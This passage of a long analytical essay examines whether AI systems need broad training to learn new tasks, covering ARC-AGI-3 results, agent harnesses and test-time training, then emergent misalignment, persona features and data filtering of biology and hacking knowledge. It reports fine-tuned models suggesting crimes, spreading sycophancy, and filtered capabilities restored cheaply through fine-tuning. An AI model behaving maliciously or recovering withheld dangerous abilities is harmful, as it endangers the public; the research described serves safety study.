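where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100% that passes through 50% when C equals D. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, the formula would predict 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

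The formula fits well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation in benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% in those with more than 25. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on a test of software engineering and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the reverse. In a related analysis of nearly the same data, two numbers explain most of the variation. The one that explains more is general capability, and the other distinguishes models that are strong at code but weak at vision and mathematics.

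A good fit doesn't show that one underlying ability produces all the scores. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts reading ability quite well, because both increase with age. Similarly, the models in the data come from several years in which developers increased computing power, improved their methods and added training data for many fields at once. Newer models would be better at nearly everything even if no skill transferred to another.

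Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject placing minds on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it covers more goals and more environments. There are a huge number of both and no correct way to weigh them, so equally reasonable methods might give the same system very different scores. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They don't think such mistakes disprove general intelligence, any more than optical illusions do in people.

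Ho and colleagues concede that no single number fully describes a model, and that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence on the results. Their number is still useful for predicting scores on the kinds of tests people choose to write, which are weighted towards mathematics and reasoning. It is much less useful to a hospital that needs to know whether a particular system overlooks hairline fractures, because an uneven system can score highly overall and still miss them.

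### Language, logic, vision and common knowledge

Language has the strongest claim to be installed in advance, mostly because a system that understands it can be taught other things. A hospital can explain osteoporosis to such a system or give it the department's manual. Some systems, such as AlphaGo Zero, can do without language, but only where a score can replace instructions. A system may be able to learn some language without reading very widely, since the models that Hassid and colleagues trained from scratch could follow a mathematical question. It would need a good deal more language to talk to a worried patient.

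The useful part of logic seems to be a few habits, such as dividing a problem into cases, checking each step and abandoning an approach that isn't working. Models have picked these up from poker, puzzles and mathematics, so no single source is essential. The evidence for teaching formal logic first, as a separate subject, is weaker. Cheng and colleagues found a benefit in one small model, and the model that Yang and colleagues trained on logic problems gained only 3.4 points on other puzzles.

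None of these training experiments taught a model to see, so they don't show whether vision helps in other fields. The benchmark results suggest that vision is fairly separate from other skills, because a model can be excellent at programming and poor with images. A software company could therefore use a model without vision, though a hospital would need one that can see. Vision also takes a great deal of data to learn, which is a reason to teach it early to any system that might do physical or medical work.

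Common knowledge is the hardest to assess because it has no clear boundary. Transfer seems to depend on earlier reading, which suggests that a system needs a lot of common knowledge. Similarly, when Yamaguchi and colleagues removed web pages from the later training data, the benefit of the bracket course collapsed. The best evidence that a little may be enough comes from Hassid and colleagues, who closed most of the gap with a small amount of pretraining. But they tested only mathematics and programming, where the question usually contains nearly all the facts the solver needs. By contrast, a scan of a broken hip doesn't show that people of 80 often live alone, or that their bedrooms are often upstairs.

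## Whether systems can master an unfamiliar task when it arrives

A system can have all the right fundamentals and still know nothing about a particular task. *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* proposes testing how well a system learns such a task by giving it new games, since a sufficiently new game resembles nothing in the training data. Lunt doesn't trust mathematics competitions for this purpose because outsiders can't tell which similar problems a model has already seen. The November 2025 post predicted that newer self-supervised models would "barely improve" at new games at least as complex as chess, even while their scores on ordinary benchmarks kept rising.

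### Games without instructions

Four months later, the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 new games (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and require only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that things fall. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random play sometimes wins it, and the later ones combine rules from earlier levels.

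The foundation scores a system by how few actions it takes compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. For each level,

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

up to a cap that gives only a little credit for beating people. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

An ordinary person would score below 100%. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two finished it. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it, so it excludes people who got stuck. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

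The designers checked that the games differ by asking whether one program could solve two of them in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. Only games with nearly the same solution would fail this test. If two solutions ran to 100 lines each and shared 80 of them, a joint program would need 120 lines (the 80 shared lines plus 20 for each game). That is more than half of the combined 200, so the games would pass. The games may therefore have much in common, although the designers gave the hidden games mechanics that overlap little with those of the public ones.

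### From under 1% to almost 100%

When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find out why the next models were doing no better. The models could identify the effects of their actions but couldn't use them to work out how the game worked. They also kept mistaking the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. Critics of broad learning could cite this as a strong example of prior knowledge hindering a system on a new task.

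Winning a level didn't always help either. Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required the character to push things, and the model never recovered. ARC Prize calls this "wrong compression", because the model had reduced its observations to a confident but false theory. GPT-5.5, by contrast, often came up with the right idea but failed to settle on it.

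Scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports those the foundation released on 4 December. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, while an adapter lets a model use the memory features its company designed for it.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Company's adapter |
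|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

With its adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has understood how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even after they became able to win.

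The score counts a system's actions but not the computing used to choose them, which was expensive. GPT-6 Astra's best run with the standard harness cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 each, while human testers received about $13 per game plus small bonuses. Whether the cost matters depends on the job. A hospital that sees three cases of a rare disease a year would gladly pay for the computing if the system could learn from those three.

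Smaller systems improved too. The foundation also runs a competition in which entries must work offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%, which left the $700,000 grand prize unclaimed. The winning score on the older ARC-AGI-2, a set of static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same figure for the winner, Yi-Chia Chen.

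### What a harness adds

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from what GPT-6 Astra could remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the problem for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness passes a model's visible reply to the next turn but discards its private reasoning after every action. It also drops the oldest messages once the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters, which is enough for about 40 pictures of the 4,096-cell grid. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again before each move, with only part of the record available.

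OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised conversations that grew too long instead of cutting off their beginnings. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

GPT-6 Astra's scores at different levels of effort also suggest that forgetting was the problem, since more reasoning evidently couldn't make up for it. With the standard harness, the model scored from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much developers let it reason. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning.

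The standard harness lets a model choose what to write down, and GPT-6 Astra's notes became very compact. It invented a shorthand for each game. For example, "retract10 to2" meant changing the length of the mechanism with colour number 10. Earlier models had also written notes, but ARC Prize thought GPT-6 Astra's stood out for their precision. Only four months earlier, GPT-5.5 had struggled to commit to any description of a game.

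Some researchers go further and have the model write the rules as a program. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema that does this. The model first decides what the objects are and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts what each action will do, and tests it on the moves it has already made. If a prediction doesn't match the record, the model revises the program. Once the predictions match, the model can test a plan in the program before acting in the game. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games using Schema, without any change to its weights.

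That figure is somewhat inflated, because Schema reran games that scored below 80% with more reasoning and kept the better result. The public games are also the easier ones. But other harnesses that test programs have done as well or better on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one, Retrodict, that lets a model act on a theory only after the theory reproduces everything that has happened so far. It scored 99.9% for $654.

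A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of the task, in which case the designers have done some of the learning. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0% on another. This is why the foundation at first allowed no such help in its official scoring. The Decoder reports that Chollet later accepted general-purpose settings as fair, as long as nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. Retained reasoning and compaction meet both conditions.

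Hand-built tools may matter less than they did. Tufa Labs won an earlier round of the competition with a fairly small model, Qwen 3.6 27B, that plays by writing Python and simply drops its oldest messages. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-built tools made the model perform worse, and attributed its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images.

### Selecting in files instead of weights

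A model that decides what to write down is, in a sense, selecting what to learn. Wu, Passenger and Song (2026), in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, examined how well one agent did this. Its weights were fixed, so it had to store everything it learned in files. It wrote programs to analyse the game and notes to itself, while the harness logged every move. Wu and colleagues followed 4,786 programs through seven runs and treated each new level as a new task, because a method that wins one level can fail on the next.

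The agent abandoned 74% of the programs it had written before a change of level. When it rewrote one, it tended to keep the general rules and drop the details. In one game, its simulator for the sixth level kept five functions that contained the rules from the fifth level, and replaced four that described things like the pieces on the board and how to win. It is not obvious that Lunt's seven-year-old, who ignores calculus, is being more selective than the agent.

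Nobody told the agent to organise its memory like this, and its broad training had not taught it to ignore useless patterns from the start. A system can therefore learn to select useful patterns even if its pretraining was not selective. Lunt attributes selection in people to their values, whereas this agent had little to guide it except whether it had cleared a level.

But the agent could discard information so freely because the harness kept everything. If it discarded a program that turned out to matter, it could work out the contents again from the log. That is much closer to taking in everything and selecting afterwards than to Lunt's proposal. Keeping everything can also be efficient. Strands Agents, whose software ran the agent, cites a finding that keeping the full history in a log and retrieving only the relevant parts used about a fifth as many tokens as two specialised harnesses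 with similar scores.

The agent also made mistakes about what to keep. In one game, the action that brought two markers together changed direction from one level to the next. In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent carried the old direction into the new level. In two of them, it then rewrote its program to take the direction as an input, which solved the problem. In the third, it corrected the direction, carried the correction to the next level, and was wrong again. Its notes were worse than its programs, because it never deleted anything from them. One file contained a correct description of the player, a later correction that was wrong, and a revision that restored the original.

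Selection seems to depend much more on the model than on the harness. With nearly the same set-up, the runs with Claude Opus 5 scored between 97% and almost 100%, one with Opus 4.7 scored 47%, and three with a small Qwen model scored 7% or 8%. The runs also differed in their instructions and in how many moves the agent could plan at once, so Wu and colleagues decline to rank the models. Even so, a folder for notes did not make up for a weak model. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, similarly found that no single component explained the performance of a leading competition entry. The entry recorded confirmed rules, rejected theories and useful programs in files, but it also relied on a strong open model and a lot of engineering to fit that model on one graphics card.

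There is less evidence that such an agent gets better at learning. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested whether agents benefit from their experience over a long series of tasks. One set-up of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro saved over a third of its usual spending on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it had seen before, but nothing on new ones. An agent that kept its own files saved nothing measurable on either, compared with the same agent with its files wiped. A radiologist who has learned to read chest scans should find the next kind of scan a little easier, but so far agents that learn only through files don't seem to get a similar benefit from earlier tasks.

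### Whether the forecast was wrong

Lunt's forecast was about games at least as complex as chess, and these games are much simpler. People can finish most of them in a few minutes. Their rules are fixed, nothing happens by chance, and there is no opponent trying to win. The difficulty is in finding out the rules, whereas the rules of chess fit on a page and the difficulty is in playing well. If a puzzle has five keys and the solution takes ten actions, a program that knows the rules can try all 5¹⁰ sequences, about ten million. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead gives about 600 trillion continuations, and the game is probably still far from over.

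OpenAI mentions a game somewhat closer to what Lunt had in mind: *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game that came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended. The model won a randomly generated challenge in the game. But the game is a sequel, and people had written a great deal about the original.

In August, Import AI (2026) described a harder test of discovery called DiG-bench, in which players have to find out undocumented things about unfamiliar games. On its seventh tier, models succeeded about 20% of the time, while individual people reached 100%. The newsletter's guess was that models would match people by mid-2027. That was before GPT-6 Astra, and ARC-AGI-3 shows that such a gap can close quickly.

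The forecast was also about self-supervised models, and developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning to self-supervised pretraining. The foundation reported in March 2026 that models without any further reasoning stage still did badly on ARC-AGI-1, its original set of puzzles, which take people about 30 seconds each. Lunt may therefore have been right about pretraining alone. But the post's broader conclusion was that the bet on such models would fail because they would keep failing at new and difficult problems.

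Mathematics provides strong evidence against that conclusion. Faisal notes that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. There was no earlier solution to copy, although the field was familiar because the models had read an enormous amount of mathematics. In July, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could settle a longstanding conjecture about graphs yet score only 7.8% on puzzles that ordinary people can do. The harness was partly responsible for this gap. Another reason may be that a new problem in a well-documented field is easier for these models than a simple problem in a field with no documents.

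The scores may also reflect training on similar games. The foundation believes that developers trained earlier models, perhaps unintentionally, on large numbers of puzzles resembling ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 3 once referred to the colours in a puzzle by the correct code numbers without having been told the code. Developers could likewise have trained their models on imitations of the public ARC-AGI-3 games after March. If the models needed thousands of similar games before they could learn a new one quickly, that training would be a form of breadth in advance. Even then, Lunt's forecast would look badly wrong about unfamiliar rules, though it has not yet been tested on unfamiliar games as deep as chess.

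### Specialising by changing the weights

A system that had to become superhuman at such a deep game would probably have to change its weights. DeepMind showed that this could work with AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues described in *Science* in 2018. AlphaZero used one algorithm to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but the researchers trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights and having it play against itself. The chess network played 44 million games in about nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips, and overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours.

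The AlphaZero algorithm can learn chess, shogi and Go, but each trained network is competent at only one of them. None of the networks had any broad knowledge before training, so AlphaZero is a counterexample to the claim that a system must know a lot in general before it can excel at something. However, its developers gave it the exact rules and practically unlimited practice, whereas a hospital can't let a system learn diagnosis by making millions of mistakes on real patients.

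AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for mathematical proof, combines broad preparation with specialised training on a single problem. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It first trained on tens of millions of problems that another model had translated into Lean. When this wasn't enough for a hard problem, a language model generated many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations. AlphaProof tried to prove them, and reinforcement learning updated its weights after each success. It learned methods from the easier variants that worked on harder ones, until it could prove the original.

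The variants therefore also supplied the early successes that reinforcement learning needs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants fully solved. The hardest took up to three days. AlphaProof was slower than the contestants, who had four and a half hours for each set of three problems, but three days is a short time to become an expert. AlphaProof depended on a model with enough mathematical knowledge to generate useful variants.

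Other researchers have tackled the foundation's static puzzles with test-time training, which updates a model's weights on the task at hand. Each puzzle comes with a few examples of a grid before and after some change. A developer can make more examples by rotating the grids or swapping the colours, train the model on them briefly, and then have it answer. Test-time training was the breakthrough in the 2024 competition, raising the top score on ARC-AGI-1 to 53.5%. It was also part of the winning entry in 2025, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports cost only $0.20 per puzzle.

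Very little prior knowledge can be enough to solve coloured-grid puzzles, although the networks described here still had some fundamentals specific to grids. CompressARC, one of ARC Prize's 2025 award winners, started from random weights and trained only on the puzzle it was solving. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles but only 4% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 ones. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that reached 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2 after 90 minutes of training from scratch. It trained on many puzzles together, and Vakde notes that the training puzzles contain every concept the evaluation puzzles require. By December 2026, a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had reached 36% on ARC-AGI-2.

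It is less obvious why further training on one task should help a broadly trained model that has already seen plenty of similar data. In *Specialization after Generalization* (2025), Jonas Hübotter and colleagues suggest that even very large models are too small to represent everything in their data well at once, so general training leaves them with a compromise. Any single task involves only a few of the concepts a model has learned, and brief training on related examples lets it devote its capacity to those few at the expense of the rest.

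Suppose a model can draw only straight lines and has to fit the curve *y* = *x*² for values of *x* from 0 to 10. The best single line predicts 33.3 at *x* = 5, where the true value is 25. If the model refits its line using only the points from 4 to 6, it predicts 25.3. The new line is far off at *x* = 10, but that doesn't matter if the model can refit when somebody asks about 10.

Hübotter and colleagues found support for their premise in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where a few shared concepts could account for images with related content. In their experiments with images and text, specialising helped most when the model was small for its task, and the advantage shrank as models grew. On this account, Lunt is right that breadth uses up capacity, but the remedy is to generalise first and specialise afterwards, because the model uses concepts from its general training to recognise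 which examples are related. A hospital might retrain its system for an hour on the 200 old scans most like a new one, but the system could find those scans only if it had already learned enough about what makes two scans alike.

### What has to come first

In-context learning also depends on earlier training. In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023), Allan Raventós and colleagues measured how varied that training must be. They trained small transformers on very simple tasks, each defined by a hidden list of eight numbers that determined how an input led to an output. The network saw a few inputs with slightly noisy outputs and had to predict the output for the next input. The researchers varied the number of different tasks in pretraining, then tested the network on tasks it had never met.

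When pretrained on too few tasks, the network treated every new task as one of the old ones. Its predictions were close to the kind of weighted average that an ideal predictor of chess games would use, with pretraining tasks in place of kinds of player. Suppose a network has learned only two rules, "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 3", and is then given examples of multiplying by 5. The average gives nearly all the weight to the nearest learned rule, so the network will keep multiplying by 3 however many examples it gets. The models that treated every new game as Breakout made a similar mistake.

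At around 16,000 pretraining tasks, the network's behaviour changed. It began to fit each new task from its examples, about as well as a standard statistical method that ignores the list of old tasks. The ideal predictor of the pretraining data would still have relied on that list, since every example came from it, so the network could learn new tasks only because it fell short of that ideal. Lunt suspects that anything better than present methods will do worse at minimising loss. This is a very small example in which minimising the training loss perfectly would have prevented the network from learning new tasks.

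The experiment supports breadth within one type of task. The networks needed a great many different tasks, but all were of the same type, and none required facts about anything else. A future radiologist might likewise benefit from practising thousands of kinds of diagnosis without studying law. Nobody knows where the threshold lies for such tasks, or whether there is a sharp one.

In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that an agent must contain a world model if it can pursue a wide enough range of goals that take many steps. A world model here gives the probability of each possible next state after each action in each state. Anybody who can watch the agent's choices can recover this model from them, even if its developers never built one in.

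The proof works by offering the agent carefully chosen goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The agent will pull it 100 times, and must choose beforehand whether success means the door opening at most *k* times or more than *k* times. A competent agent will choose "more than" when *k* is 29 or less, and "at most" when *k* is 30 or more. The switching point reveals the 30%, so the agent must already have contained that information. The largest possible error in this estimate shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the number of steps grows, so making the goals four times as long at least halves it.

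The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in, that the rules stay the same, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. A hospital satisfies hardly any of these assumptions, since doctors can't see everything about a patient's condition and some changes are irreversible. The agent must also come reasonably close to the best possible performance on every goal up to a certain length. If its goals concerned only a few features of the world, it might need only a model of those features, perhaps in the form of the compact summaries that LeCun wants systems to predict.

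Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent with only immediate goals needn't contain a world model. A system that labels one scan at a time could therefore be excellent without one, but a system that plans a year of treatment would need some way to predict each drug's effects. The theorem leaves open when the agent has to acquire its model. An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 starts the first level of a game without a model of it and writes one as it plays.

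## Whether competence acquired on demand stays narrow

An agent that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game might also work out how to break into a computer network. If developers can make an excellent AI radiologist without general competence, they can leave out hacking and virology, and nobody has to trust the system not to misuse those abilities. But if every excellent AI radiologist has to start as a general learner, it may acquire the omitted abilities as soon as a task calls for them. The dispute about breadth therefore matters for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

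### How bad advice spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, produced broad misalignment, as insecure code does. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each field and had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then gave every copy 44 prompts designed to reveal malicious or unethical behaviour. Copies trained on correct answers didn't become broadly misaligned.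 A copy trained on bad car advice responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

Reinforcement learning had the same effect on a reasoning model when the grader rewarded wrong answers. A score contains far less information than thousands of written answers, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training drew on something already in the model. They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

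Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used a similar method on four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web pages for text associated with those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

If this explanation is right, broad pretraining is partly the cause. A network trained only on car manuals would have no examples of villains to imitate, so training it on bad car advice would presumably make it wrong only about cars. However, these experiments concern what a model is inclined to do, not what it can do, since GPT-4o could already describe Ponzi schemes before it was trained to give bad advice.

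The effect can also be reversed with little data. Wang and colleagues eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by fine-tuning the model on about 200 harmless examples. When they trained models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports broad misalignment in models trained on human answers to chemistry questions from a website. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some.

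### Why the narrow lesson is harder to learn

Suppose a model is meant to learn to give reckless financial advice but stay sensible about everything else. It could shift towards a reckless character it learned in pretraining. Or it could learn to be reckless only when the subject is money, which is more complicated. If every training example is about money, training doesn't penalise the simpler solution.

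Anna Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that the general solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying how the size of the weight updates changed during training on risky financial advice. No run learned the advice equally well while behaving much better elsewhere. In most of their experiments, the better a model learned the narrow data, the more broadly misaligned it became.

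Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a formula for how far the behaviour spreads. They trained five models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and measured the proportion of unsafe answers inside the training field and in others, such as DIY. The two proportions approximately follow

Φ⁻¹(*p* outside) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(*p* inside)

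where Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For each pair of fields, much the same α and β fitted models of different sizes from different developers. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or other common settings mostly moved a model along the line. In other words, these changes reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less.

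Restricting which layers could change had more effect. For medical training and DIY questions, the slope β was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. If α were −1 in both cases and 95% of the medical answers were unsafe, about 51% of the DIY answers would be unsafe with the first slope and about 35% with the second. Training only the later layers therefore limits how far the unsafe behaviour spreads, but much of it still carries over to DIY questions.

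Choosing which layers to train did not confine sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, to one subject. Models that learned to flatter people who asked about law flattered people who asked about sport just as much. Flattery may depend very little on the subject.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on one task, without special instructions, can cause later learning under particular instructions to spread more widely. If a system specialises repeatedly, its fifth job might therefore affect its general behaviour more than its first did.

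### Leaving a subject out of training

Developers may be able to remove a technical subject from training data, though they can't easily remove villains from everything people have written. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a second model in the final stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the missing biology, they did no better than chance when they couldn't compare the possible answers.

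Removing whole documents from training data wastes useful text, since an article about growing vegetables may be discarded for one mention of salmonella. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with a seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about a thirtieth.

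The model with tokens removed scored close to chance on medical exams, but did only slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects. Some of the filtered models' answers were nonsense, such as that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. At this scale, then, a model can be competent at many things without learning medicine.

Some competence still carries over from neighbouring subjects. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences but left out those from viruses. Ordinary models got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The filtered models achieved 36% of that improvement, and 99% of the ordinary models' improvement on other proteins.

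O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small part of it, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing any particular facts. This would explain why a developer might successfully filter out virology and still have a model that becomes malicious after being trained on bad car advice.

### What it costs to put the subject back

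Filtering pretraining data withstands much more fine-tuning than safeguards added after pretraining, which a few hundred steps can often undo. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the missing biology. But that is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50. Restoring their own largest model's lost performance on viral proteins cost at most about $80.

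These figures hold only if somebody already has the right data. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good data may be the main obstacle, and note that the biology collection they used came from a project that cost over $200,000. But their filtered models could also answer questions about the missing biology without retraining when given a passage that contained the answer. A system that can search a library may therefore be able to fill such gaps quickly.

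An attacker who wants a model to help build a weapon and a hospital that wants it to do radiology would use the same procedure, which is to fine-tune it on the missing subject. Experiments on how well filtering holds up against fine-tuning therefore also measure how readily a model learns. A system that could learn any occupation from a few examples, as Sutskever hopes, would also need only a few examples to learn whatever its developers had left out. Filtering therefore works poorly for systems that specialise on demand, unless developers can make them slow to learn particular subjects.

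Developers may be able to limit which skills a system can acquire quickly. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary pretraining with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with a billion weights then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. If this works at larger scales, a system could learn most jobs quickly but a few forbidden ones slowly.

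It would still be hard to decide where the forbidden subject ends. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that dangerous and harmless knowledge in a field share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. A hospital, for example, needs a system that knows how infections spread. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested ways of deleting an ability after training, using harmless examples such as running code. No method both withstood attempts to restore the ability and left related skills intact.

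Another approach is to decide in advance where in the network the knowledge will go. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training a model so that what it learns about one subject collects in a particular set of weights, which developers can then remove. Unlabelled text on the subject also tends to affect those weights, so labelling mistakes do less harm than they do with filtering. A developer could use this method to give virologists a complete model and everybody else a reduced one.

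### Programming without hacking

Hacking is harder to leave out than medicine because it has so much in common with programming, which customers want. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws the more training it received after pretraining (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot traced this to security content in a general collection of training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

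Moonshot's test gives a model a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The model has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

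The full gain over K3 was therefore 57.2 percentage points, and 47.7 of them, or 83%, remained after the cuts. Most of the new hacking ability seems to have come from learning to program and to carry out long tasks. However, a difference in points understates the effect of the cuts when scores are near 100%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%.

The knowledge may also have been in the model all along. Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with far more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields. K3's original pretraining data presumably included a good deal about security, and practice at other tasks could have made that knowledge usable. In that case, the result shows how hard it is to keep existing knowledge dormant, not that a model can work out hacking from programming alone. The filter may also have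 missed some of the relevant material.

K3 may also be a misleading baseline. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, which refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks. If so, K3 was weaker at hacking than its general ability would predict, and almost any further training might have helped it catch up.

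The comparison between 90.5% and 81% is more informative, because both versions had the additional training and differed mainly in the security material. To measure transfer properly, Moonshot would have to pretrain a model without that material and then give it the same programming practice. But whichever explanation is right, removing the security material from the later stages of training didn't produce a model that was good at programming but bad at hacking.

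### Testing a system that goes on learning

Developers usually test a model for dangerous abilities before release, with its weights fixed, so the tests measure what it can already do. Suppose two systems both score no better than chance on a test of dangerous biology, but one could reach expert level after reading ten papers and the other would need ten thousand. The test can't distinguish them. A system that began like Sutskever's teenager, eager but ignorant, would pass nearly every test of this kind, but passing would be very weak evidence of what it could do a month later.

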